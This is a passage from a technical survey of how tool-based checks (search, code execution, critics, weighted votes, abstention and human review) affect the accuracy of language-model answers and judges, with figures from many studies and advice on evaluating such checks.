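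With the small model Qwen3.5-4B and no special training, the second agent raised the average score on five search benchmarks from 51.8 to 55.5. More than half of that gain came from WideSearch, which tests how many facts an agent can collect, not whether it keeps a wrong answer. On the other four, the average rose by only 2 points, and the GAIA score fell from 65.0 to 62.1. After training to use the second agent's reports, the system scored 64.7, compared with 52.8 when the researchers removed the second agent. The difference may be partly because the system had learned to rely on the reports. Because the second agent works during the search, these scores don't show how well it would judge finished answers.

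A critic can also help without a search tool. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge the answers. In one version, the strong model argued for its own answer. In another, a second copy of the strong model could agree or disagree. With this critic, false confirmations fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three of five pairs of models, while false rejections hardly changed. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing measurable.

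In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own after the critic responded. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests giving the verifier a critic's objection as a claim to test, for instance by running the input that supposedly breaks a program.

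Telling a search model to look for opposing evidence does not guarantee a better answer. Xiao and Yu tried telling models to seek contrary evidence and to read both sides after a wrong suggestion. Some models opened more contrary documents but became less accurate, while others became more accurate without opening many more.

In an experiment on the order of search results, the first page always held one document for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and only their order changed. In the 58 trials where the wrong document came first but Opus 5 opened the right one, it never chose the wrong answer. When it didn't open the right document, it chose the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5 chose the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document. Preventing these errors therefore requires giving Opus a reason to open the right document and helping MiniMax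 judge what it reads.

When the models received the full text of all the evidence at the start, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. This suggests having code fetch the pages on both sides and pass their full text to the verifier. The comparison isn't exact, because the models no longer had to search, and real pages are much longer than these documents, which were about 18 words each.

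### Planting known errors

Someone who runs a check can test it by inserting answers known to be wrong and counting how many pass. This shows where the check needs repair, though it doesn't correct any verdict by itself. The easiest error to plant is an answer with no content. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which model verifiers received single symbols or stock opening phrases in place of answers. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. A filter that discards such answers before they reach the verifier would remove this weakness.

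Planted errors can also show whether a tool helps enough to justify using it. Findeis and colleagues generated pairs of long factual answers, put errors into one answer of each pair and asked judges to pick the better one. With a short prompt, GPT-4o chose the answer without planted errors 63% of the time, and a search tool raised this to 81%. But a more detailed prompt, which also had the judge write its own answer, reached 78% without search and 80% with it. Without planted errors to measure accuracy, the tool could easily have been credited with an improvement that a better prompt nearly matched.

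Invented errors, however, are usually a poor test for shared errors. If someone plants 68 as the price of the jacket, the program that calculates 60 × 1.25 rejects it, and the check looks sound. But the program still accepts 75, because the verifier makes that mistake itself. In the formula above, planted errors mostly measure $g$ and reveal little about $c$. A better test uses the generator's own wrong answers, as identified by people or an answer key.

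Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used wrong answers to revise their checking functions. The largest gain came on a benchmark of function calls, where the F1 score of the checking functions written by GPT-5.4 rose from 30.1 to 85.1. On another model's answers, however, the revised functions scored 49.7, the same as the first drafts. Functions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro for the same benchmark did improve on the other model's answers, from 23.7 to 74.3. Anyone who changes the model that generates the answers should therefore collect wrong answers from the new model and test the check again.

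## Selecting, revising or withholding an answer after the check

T1's filter discards every answer that fails the check. This is reasonable when the generator has written 64 answers to a question, but often it has written only one, and a failed answer may still be right. Suppose a generator answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the verifier passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 63 of the 72 answers that pass are right, and so are 7 of the 28 that fail. A system can revise those 28, give them less weight in a vote, withhold them or send them to a person instead of discarding them.

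### Revising: the CRITIC loop

The CRITIC system that Gou and colleagues built in 2023 revises answers in a loop:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It sends a query about the answer to a tool and writes a critique based on the evidence.
3. If the critique finds the answer correct, the loop returns the answer and ends.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new answer from the question, the old answer and the critique, and goes back to step 2.
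5. After a fixed number of rounds, the loop returns the latest answer, even if it never passed.

In the maths tests, the model wrote its answer as a Python program. The interpreter ran it and returned the result or an error message, and the model could revise the program up to four times. Revision ended early if the result stayed the same for two revisions in a row.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. SVAMP consists of short word problems, and TabMWP of problems about tables.

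| Model | Test | First answer | Revised with interpreter | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GSM8K | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| ChatGPT | SVAMP | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| ChatGPT | TabMWP | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 70.1 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | SVAMP | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | TabMWP | 64.6 | 87.6 | 84.9 |

Gou and colleagues ran these tests in early 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT gained 5.7 points on GSM8K, but only 1.2 of those points depended on the interpreter. On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points with or without the interpreter.

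The interpreter added little because it only ran the generator's own program. Running it exposes a crash or an absurd result, such as a negative number of apples, but not a wrong method that gives a plausible number. Gou and colleagues sorted ChatGPT's 363 wrong first answers on GSM8K by type of error. The loop had corrected 35 of the 61 with unreasonable results but only 75 of the 281 with reasoning errors.

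Search made more difference on AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, where revision raised ChatGPT's share of exactly matching answers from 51.8% to 62.0% with Google and to 55.2% without it. ChatGPT had not searched before giving its first answers, and Kamoi and colleagues object to this kind of comparison. When the first answers already came from a search, revision still raised the AmbigNQ score from 52.0% to 60.4%, but lowered the HotpotQA score from 39.1% to 37.9%.

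Gou and colleagues also report starred results, such as 83.9% for ChatGPT on GSM8K, from runs in which the loop revised only the answers that the answer key marked as wrong. The loop therefore couldn't spoil a right answer. In the ordinary run, 956 of 1,319 first answers were right. The loop corrected 117 wrong answers and spoiled 41 right ones, which left 1,032 right, or 78.2%. A user without an answer key can't avoid those 41 losses. The starred score also implies about 151 corrections instead of 117, presumably because the loop revised wrong answers that the model would otherwise have accepted.

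If $a$ is again the share of first answers that are right, $w$ the share of wrong answers that the loop corrects and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils, revision helps only when

$$(1-a)\,w > a\,b$$

Here $w$ was 32.2% and $b$ was 4.3%. At these rates, revision would stop helping once the generator was right 88% of the time, and a generator that was right 95% of the time would lose about 2.5 percentage points. A stronger model would have different rates, but it would also have fewer errors to correct and more right answers that revision could make wrong. It is therefore safer to revise only answers that fail a reliable check, and to keep the first answer unless the new one passes.

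Another option is to discard the failed answer and draw a new one. Gou and colleagues compared this with revision, using the answer key in both cases. Revision did better on AmbigNQ for every model they tested, but fresh answers did better on HotpotQA for all three sizes of Llama 2. A critique can help or mislead the model, and a fresh attempt doesn't use it.

### Reweighting: verified answers get more votes

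When there are several answers to a question, the verdict can change how much each one counts. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give every answer one vote and every verified answer $\omega$ votes. Their system, T3RL, returns

$$\tilde{y} = \underset{a}{\arg\max} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \,\mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \omega & \text{if answer } i \text{ passes} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

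where $a_i$ is the $i$-th sampled answer, and $\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if that answer equals $a$ and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose five samples give a wrong answer and three give the right one, so a majority vote returns the wrong answer. One of the wrong samples and all three right samples pass the check. If each passing sample counts as $\omega = 3$ votes, the wrong answer gets 4 + 3 = 7 votes and the right one gets 9. With $\omega = 2$, they tie at 6.

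If every sample fails the check, each still has one vote, so the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote and needs no separate fallback. This may be common, because false rejections tend to cluster. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, with one program per task. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything they were given. In one batch of 222 programs, 68 to 75 did so. Such a program would remove every right answer to its task if used as a filter, but it has no effect on the result of a weighted vote.

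Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on questions without known answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and training rewards those that match the most frequent one. If that answer is wrong, training makes the error more frequent. In T3RL, Liao and colleagues replaced this majority vote with the weighted vote. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters wrote a program to solve each problem, and an answer passed if it matched the program's result.

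The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved, with the standard deviation across runs. AMC, like AIME, is a set of competition problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 ± 2.0 | 28.6 ± 4.5 | 32.7 ± 2.7 |
| With majority vote | 15.8 ± 2.1 | 48.9 ± 1.6 | 73.0 ± 3.8 |
| With weighted vote | 20.8 ± 1.6 | 50.9 ± 2.7 | 74.6 ± 3.2 |

The five-point gain on AIME is much larger than the spread, although on a test of 30 problems it amounts to one and a half problems. The 1.6-point gain on MATH500 is smaller than the spread. But the weighted vote did better in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests, so it is fairly certain that weighting helps.

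Liao and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time. Without the interpreter, the verifier still raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 18.3%, so the interpreter accounts for about half of the total gain. A 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 20.0% without the interpreter and 21.7% with it. When the generator checked its own answers, the score was only 16.7%, although two other models did almost as well checking their own answers as they did with the separate verifier.

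The best weight for this model was 5, and a weight of 2 scored within 0.4 points of it. Discarding unverified answers was less reliable. The verifier passed only 41% to 59% of the right answers, depending on the generator, so a filter would discard about half of them. Fewer than 40% of the answers the verifier passed were right, but a pass is still useful evidence.

An even weaker verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, lowered the average score of an equally small generator from 15.7% to 14.3%. It often wrote a program that just printed the generator's answer instead of solving the problem. A reliable check can help far more than checking did in mathematics. On logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, training with a majority vote lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. With verdicts from Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

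The weighted vote also works without training, though the gains are small. With 16 samples per problem, it raised the AIME score from 19.2% to 20.8% and the MATH500 score from 65.0% to 65.5%. T1's filter, without its reward model, scored 20.0% and 66.3% in the same comparison but used about twice as many tokens. The filter probably did comparably well because T1 generates four programs to check each answer and keeps the answer if any one of them passes it, so fewer right answers are rejected.

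### Combining several verdicts on one answer

With several verdicts on the same answer, the system needs a rule for turning them into one. If each check passes a right answer with probability $s$, independently of the others, then with three checks a right answer passes with probability

- $1-(1-s)^3$ if any pass is enough,
- $3s^2-2s^3$ if a majority must pass,
- $s^3$ if all must pass.

The same formulas with $f$ in place of $s$ give the chance that a wrong answer passes. The table uses the numbers from the start of this section, with $a$ = 70%, $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 30%.

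| Rule | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers passed | Share of answers that pass | Accuracy of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10.0% | 30.0% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 65.7% | 89.6% | 78.0% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 21.6% | 74.5% | 91.3% |
| All three | 27.1% | 2.7% | 51.8% | 98.4% |

Accepting an answer if any check passes almost eliminates false rejections but more than doubles false confirmations. Requiring every check to pass does the reverse. Requiring a majority to pass reduces both kinds of error here, because each check is correct more than half the time on both right and wrong answers.

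The real gains are smaller when the checks share errors, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) also shows.

A majority vote can also make results worse. Iyengar shows that this happens when voting raises the pass rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. If a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a majority of three passes 97.2% and 78.4%. The first rate grows by 8% and the second by 12%, so the accuracy of the passed answers falls slightly. The opposite problem occurs when the checks are too strict. If each passes only a third of right answers, a majority of three passes just 26%. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), majority voting was the best or second-best method on 17 of 26 tasks, but last or second-last on the four where the checks passed fewer than a third of right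 answers.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) applied all three rules to the same evidence. They looked up the titles of genuine and false citations in the databases Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv.

| A citation passes if its title is in | Genuine citations rejected | False citations passed |
|---|---|---|
| all three databases | 72.9% | 16.5% |
| at least two | 20.1% | 58.3% |
| at least one | 4.9% | 74.9% |

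The strictest rule rejects most genuine citations because no database is complete. The most lenient rule passes false citations that combine a real title with, say, the wrong authors. Changing the rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better check can reduce both. The team's own program, which also compares the other details with the database record, rejected 5.1% of genuine citations and passed 18.0% of false ones. The team developed it alongside the benchmark, so it may do less well on other citations.

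Verifiers also differ in how strict they are, so a panel's results depend on which ones it includes. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested panels of one to six models, which judged 492 database queries without running them. A query passed only if every model approved it. Some single models approved nearly all the correct queries but also over 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three did slightly better. Panels of four or five approved few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. Panels that included weaker models tended to rank lowest at each size.

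### Withholding the answer

A system that can decline to answer is measured by its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its accuracy on those questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) points out that neither figure is enough alone. A system can reach perfect accuracy by answering only one easy question. In the example above, requiring three passes instead of one raises accuracy from 87.5% to 98.4% but lowers coverage from 72% to 52%.

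In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) measured this trade-off on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One model gives an answer and supports it with three to five short claims. A second model accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The system reports the answer only if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it. It treats a revision as a sign of doubt, so it withholds a revised answer even if the second model accepts it.

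With Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging, the system answered 77% of the questions and got 84.2% of those right. With GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, it answered 43% and got 97.6% right. Accuracy on the questions this second pair withheld was 34.8 points lower, at about 63%, so it withheld a right answer on roughly 36 of every 100 questions. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, some weaker pairs were at least as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, because withholding works only where the verifier has enough knowledge to tell them apart.

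Evidence that a tool improves the decision to withhold an answer comes from Gou and colleagues, who had ChatGPT rate its confidence in its own answers with and without search. They measured how often a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On AmbigNQ, the figure was 67% without search and 81% with it. Using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score, which needs no verifier, gave 76%. On HotpotQA, search and agreement both gave 83%, so agreement is a baseline that any tool check should have to beat.

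A model's stated confidence may be uninformative. In the citation tests by Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 typically stated a confidence of 0.95 whether its verdict was right or wrong, so a threshold on that number can't separate good verdicts from bad ones. Large models given too little evidence also tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining, although they are often right from memory, according to research reviewed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). It is therefore safer to test for missing evidence in code than to instruct the model to abstain when unsure.

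Results from one kind of question may not carry over to another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models check their own answers, again without tools, and withheld the 20% with the lowest confidence. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 27.1% of the remaining answers to school science questions were wrong, compared with 36.9% when the confidence score was the average probability of the answer's words. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the self-check had a higher error rate (39.5%) than the total probability of the answer (37.5%).

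### Passing answers to a person

A person can review the answers that pass, the answers that fail or only the undecided ones. In research mathematics, right answers are rare and valuable, so people usually review what passes. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many answers an expert must read for each right one found. In the letters used here, the number is

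$$1 + \frac{(1-a)f}{a\,s}$$

If 5% of answers are right, an expert who reads them all will read an average of 20 for each right one. If a check passes $s$ = 95% of right answers and $f$ = 30% of wrong ones, an expert who reads only the answers that pass will read 7 for each right one. Halving $f$ lowers this to 4.

Nie and colleagues fix the highest acceptable rate of false rejections and then try to reject as many wrong answers as possible. Polling the same verifier more times soon stopped helping. They got better results by having a model list possible errors in each part of a solution and then judge each one separately. With at most 5% false rejections on 100 competition problems, gpt-oss-120b rejected 70% of wrong solutions this way, compared with 38% for repeated polling. When no false rejections were allowed, neither method could reject any solutions until the researchers trained the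 model that judges the errors. The percentages are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds on the same solutions they scored.

Most citations are genuine, so people review the ones that fail the check. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of false citations, or 20 in a batch of 1,000. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag 18 of these, along with about 158 genuine citations. If it could freely use the team's program as a tool, it would flag all 20 but also about 420 genuine ones, because it tended to treat a single failed lookup as proof that a citation was invented.

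The tool helped much more when the program ran first and passed the model only the cases it couldn't decide, which were 237 of the 1,119 citations in the test. At the 2% rate, this arrangement would flag all 20 false citations and about 36 genuine ones, even if it flagged every case that neither stage could settle. A reviewer would read 56 entries instead of 440. This is again a best case because the program fits the benchmark closely, but the same arrangement should suit other checks in which code can settle most items.

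When a reviewer has time to check only some of the answers, choosing those on which the samples disagree can leave more errors than choosing at random. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a scenario in which 10% of questions contain a trap that makes each voter wrong 90% of the time. Unanimous votes are then wrong in 24% of cases. Checking the quarter of answers with the closest votes leaves 10.0% of final answers wrong, while checking a random quarter leaves 9.4%. If the trap makes each voter wrong only 80% of the time, checking the close votes is better than checking at random. These are calculations rather than measurements, but they are a good reason to include some unanimous answers in any review.

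### Which use suits which error rates

Whether to select, revise or withhold an answer depends on how much a pass or a fail changes the odds that it is right. These odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Let $s$ be the chance that a right answer passes the check and $f$ the chance that a wrong one does. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a pass multiplies the odds by $s/f$. By the same reasoning, a fail multiplies them by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. The table assumes a generator that is right 70% of the time.

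| Right answers passed ($s$) | Wrong answers passed ($f$) | Chance of being right after a pass | After a fail | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 98% | 11% | Discard failed answers |
| 99% | 70% | 77% | 7% | Revise or discard failed answers, but don't present a pass as confirmation |
| 40% | 2% | 98% | 59% | Accept passed answers, and check the rest in another way |
| 60% | 50% | 74% | 65% | Give verified answers slightly more weight in a vote, or drop the check |

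The second row resembles a check for a necessary property, such as whether a probability lies between 0 and 1. The third resembles a strict search that passes a claim only when a page states it outright. Each check has one poor error rate but is still useful if the system acts only on its informative verdict, which is a fail from the property check and a pass from the strict search.

Whether to withhold an answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when the chance of being right is above 80%. In the second row, it should therefore withhold even the answers that pass the check. In the third row, it should give the answers that pass and send the rest to a person.

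## Testing whether the checks improve accuracy

Adding a tool to a verifier usually also makes the prompt longer, has the model read the answer again and uses more computation. If accuracy then rises, the tool may have produced all of the gain or very little of it.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, separated these effects for mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 128 solutions to each problem. Every verifier scored the same 128, and each verifier's highest-scoring solution became its answer. Their own verifier, a trained version of Qwen3-4B, reviews each solution twice. One review goes forwards, checking whether each step follows from the one before. The other works back from the final answer to the conditions in the problem. Each review can run up to three Python programs.

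The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Gaokao2023 consists of problems from the Chinese university entrance examination.

| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, one review in words | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| Two-way review without Python | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| Two-way review with Python | 79.0 | 57.4 |

The interpreter added only 1.6 points on MATH500, or eight problems out of 500. Without the middle row, it would seem to have added 6.6. When the verifier chose from 32 or 64 solutions instead of 128, the interpreter added 0.6 and 0.2 points, respectively.

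### What to compare

A full test runs several versions of the system on the same questions:

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The generator alone, with the same tool available | The starting point |
| A majority vote over more answers, at the same total cost | The gain from extra sampling |
| The verifier without the tool | The gain from a second look |
| The verifier with the tool | The gain from the tool, compared with the row above |
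| The verifier's model answering the questions itself | Whether the gain comes from using a better model |

The generator needs the tool too, because otherwise the test has the flaw that Kamoi and colleagues found in many experiments. The last row matters when the verifier is the stronger model. If the verifier alone would solve more problems than the whole system, it makes more sense to let the verifier answer.

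All versions that check answers should check the same answers. Readers can sometimes confirm this from published figures. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used each verifier's criticism to revise one solution per problem, and reported the final accuracy and the shares of solutions that revision corrected and spoiled. Subtracting the corrected share from the final accuracy and adding back the spoiled share gives the accuracy before revision. On MATH500, this is 47.0% for the five other verifiers but 43.2% for the team's own. Either one of the published numbers is wrong or the verifiers did not all start from the same solutions.

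The methods being compared should also use about the same number of tokens. The two-way review used 8,349 tokens per solution on average, compared with 2,560 for the untrained model's single review. A fair comparison would therefore give the untrained model about three reviews per solution and average them. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a majority vote over the 128 solutions, which would have needed no verifier.

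If checking improves accuracy only slightly, the tool may not help, or the verifier may seldom use it. These problems need different fixes, and a log of tool calls helps to distinguish them. In this experiment, the verifier had not run any program for at least half of its wrong verdicts.

### How many questions a test needs

Because both versions answer the same questions, only the questions on which they differ carry information about the tool. Let $n$ be the number of questions, $n_+$ the number that only the version with the tool gets right, and $n_-$ the number that only the version without it gets right. Then

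$$\text{gain} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n_+ + n_-}}{n}$$

where the standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. A gain of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence.

The eight extra problems on MATH500 are a gain of 1.6 points, but the standard error depends on how many problems were gained and lost. If the model solved eight new problems with the interpreter and failed none that it had solved without it, the standard error is 0.6 points, and the gain is fairly convincing. If it gained 30 problems and lost 22, the standard error is 1.4 points. Anyone who reports a small gain should therefore give both counts.

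Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the check passes wrong answers or rejects right ones, so a test should report the false confirmation rate and the false rejection rate separately. The false confirmation rate is hard to measure for a good generator because it gives so few wrong answers. If the generator gets 95% of 200 questions right, it gets only ten wrong. If the check passes five of those, the estimated rate is 50%, with a standard error of 16 points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 100 wrong answers, which means asking 2,000 such questions or choosing harder ones.

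Finally, people need to check a sample of the labels. Findeis and colleagues checked all 116 maths problems in one of their tests and found two with wrong reference answers. In both cases, their judge with tools had consistently chosen the correct answer, and the test had counted this as an error. Two wrong labels in 116 hardly matter when the gain is ten points, but they could account for a gain of one or two points.

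### Search and code for existing judges

The experiments by Findeis and colleagues meet part of this standard. Their judges pick the better of two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model first decides which of three tools suit the answers: a fact-checker based on SAFE, a code interpreter or a maths version of the interpreter. The system runs the selected tools, then prompts a model to choose an answer using the results. If no tool seems useful, the original judge decides.

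The measured gain depended heavily on the baseline. In the test with planted factual errors described earlier, search added 18 points to GPT-4o's agreement with the answer key when the prompt was short, but only 2 points, or about two of the 100 pairs, when the prompt was detailed.

On the maths benchmark RewardMATH, tools again helped less with the detailed prompt than with the short one, but the remaining gain was larger. Tools raised the score from 75.4% to 92.8% with the short prompt and from 87.9% to 92.6% with the detailed one. The second gain is about 22 of 483 problems, but the figures with tools come from a single run.

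With the detailed prompt, the largest gain was on hard programming problems, where accuracy rose from 38% to 72%. A coin flip would score 50%, so 12 of those 34 points only bring accuracy up to chance. The other 22 are still a substantial gain, and it makes sense that running a program reveals more than reading it.

On hard arithmetic word problems, tools helped some judges, but no version with tools beat the detailed prompt without them. Agreement stayed around 56%. The researchers had selected these problems because GPT-4o got them wrong, and most of the judges also used GPT-4o. The test therefore concentrates on errors that the generator and judge are likely to share. An interpreter can't correct these errors if the judge misreads the problem when writing the program.

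Tools also lowered agreement by up to 9 points on easy programming problems, where GPT-4-class judges were already above 97% without them. The researchers suspect that running the code introduced new errors.

The researchers inspected 30 failures on general chat and safety questions, which they had not designed the tools for. In nine, the system had chosen the wrong tool. For example, when one answer refused a dangerous request and the other complied, it sometimes ran the fact-checker and chose the answer that complied because it was more accurate. The judge without tools also got six of those nine wrong, so using it instead would have corrected only three.

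Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o direct access to a code interpreter and web search, without the surrounding steps. This did not notably improve results on any of four test sets, and the model often failed to give its choice in the required format when given the detailed prompt. The gains above therefore depend on a procedure that specifies when and how the model uses the tools.

*Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) describes a judge called VERA and reports that search still helped it after its prompt was improved. VERA uses GPT-4o-mini to score a model's reasoning about code. It can search for documentation when the reasoning includes a claim about something like a library function's behavior. A second step lowers the score if the task was ambiguous and the reasoning doesn't account for the ambiguity.

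Accuracy here is how often sound reasoning scores higher than unsound reasoning, so guessing gives 50%. On explanations of newly written functions, a plain GPT-4o-mini judge scored 54.3%, VERA without search 64.7% and VERA with search 69.1%. On attempts to fix faults in real software projects, the scores were 51.1%, 48.1% and 64.0%, in the same order. Judging by its published significance levels, the second test appears to have only about 110 items, so the 16-point gain from search is uncertain. But search also added 5 to 8 points on two other tests, which covered code summaries and bug finding.

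### Judges trained to use tools

Training a model to use tools may help when access alone is not enough. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) introduced an early attempt, Themis, the reward model that Kang and colleagues adapted for comparison with T1. Themis was built on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and learned to call tools such as a calculator, a translator, a weather service and Google before scoring an answer.

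Themis picked the right answer in 93.3% of the pairs in its test set, compared with 75.6% for the same model trained without tools. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9% on translation questions and from 83.5% to 100% on weather questions, but only from 94.2% to 98.1% on calculator questions. On questions for Google search, it fell from 72.4% to 64.9%. The weather questions favour the tool by design, because a model can't know the weather in New York on a given day without looking it up.

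The researchers also tested whether the verdicts depended on the evidence. They changed a tool's result, for instance from "Sunny" to "Raining", so that the right answer became wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly, which means the verdicts mostly followed the altered result.

However, the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. On 150 pairs from another dataset, Themis scored 55.0%. Findeis and colleagues later ran it on their own test sets and got between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than guessing. They caution that their set-up may partly explain the low scores, and the code tool lacked the prepared tests it needs. Still, a tool check needs testing on questions from a different source than its training data.

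Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their judge, TIR-Judge, much more widely in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. The judge can write and run Python before it gives a verdict. In one example where this helped, a user asked for a letter written all in capitals, with at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B counted without running code, found 23 in one answer and 20 in the other, and chose the second on the grounds that it had more. TIR-Judge counted with a program, found 58 and 60, and rejected the second answer because it was not all in capitals.

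The main test, PPE Correctness, consists of pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to questions from five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge, given both answers, chose the right one. The trained judge started from Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with code | Trained with code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
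| College-level knowledge | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 68.8 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 60.2 |
| Programming | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| Precise instructions | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 84.0 |
| Average | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 78.0 |

Qwen3-8B gained five points in mathematics from the code tool but lost nearly as much elsewhere. Gemini, a stronger model, gained 3.2 points on average without special training, but did slightly worse with code on each of the five other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes made too many tool calls and never reached a verdict.

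When the judges scored each answer separately, code lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 61.1% to 56.7%. Its score rose from 64.2% to 72.4% in mathematics but fell from 57.4% to 34.0% on precise instructions, which accounted for all of the loss. A result so far below guessing can't come from ignorance alone, so either the judge often failed to produce usable scores or its programs repeatedly skewed its scores in the same direction.

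Training raised the Qwen judge's accuracy in comparing pairs of answers from 65.5% to 75.7%. In reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples, the judge got full credit for a right verdict only if its code ran without errors, it made no more than three tool calls and its output had the right format. A right verdict that failed any of these conditions got a tenth of the credit. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge had to reach the verdict without code to get full credit.

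The training could have improved the judge even without a tool. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data with code execution disabled. The version with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and precise instructions, but slightly worse on chat and safety. Training a separate version is a better control than switching off the tool after training, because a judge that has learned to rely on code may do unusually badly without it.

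The control shows that code contributed to the ten-point gain, but much of the gain may still come from the training itself. RM-R1, a larger judge with 32 billion parameters that reasons in words without tools, scored 75.6% on the same test, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter judge with code.

### Weak and strong generators

Xu and colleagues also used their judge to choose among 16 answers to each of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The judge compared the answers two at a time in a knockout tournament. The table gives the number of problems solved. RRM-7B is a judge of similar size that reasons in words.

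| Generator | One answer | Majority vote | RRM-7B | TIR-Judge, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 11 | 17 | 19 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion | 44 | 46 | 47 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 46 | 50 | 49 | 49 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the judge solved 19 more problems than a majority vote. For the two reasoning models, the difference was at most one problem. Their majority votes were already right on most problems, so the judge had few wrong results to correct.

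The large gains for the weaker generators do not all come from the code tool. RRM-7B, which has no tool, solved 11 more problems than the vote when choosing among Qwen2.5-32B's answers. The two judges also had different training, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of code. And a judge that can solve an AIME problem itself can recognise the right answer among 16, in which case asking the judge directly would have taken less compute.

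The check is better suited to precise instructions, because following an instruction is often harder than testing whether an answer has followed it. Qwen2.5-72B gave acceptable answers to 446 of 541 such prompts. A majority vote raised that number to 457, and the judge raised it to 476. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured the 17-point gain for GPT-4.1 on a similar task, but their checking functions helped the model revise its answer instead of choosing among several.

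### Models that already search and run code

Most of these judges and generators are from 2025 or earlier. Current models can search and run code while they answer, so a separate check has to find errors that remain after the model has used its own tools.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (*HalluHard*, 2026) measured how many errors remain after search. They asked models questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A judge then looked up the sources, read their full text where possible and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge counted an answer as hallucinated if it installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

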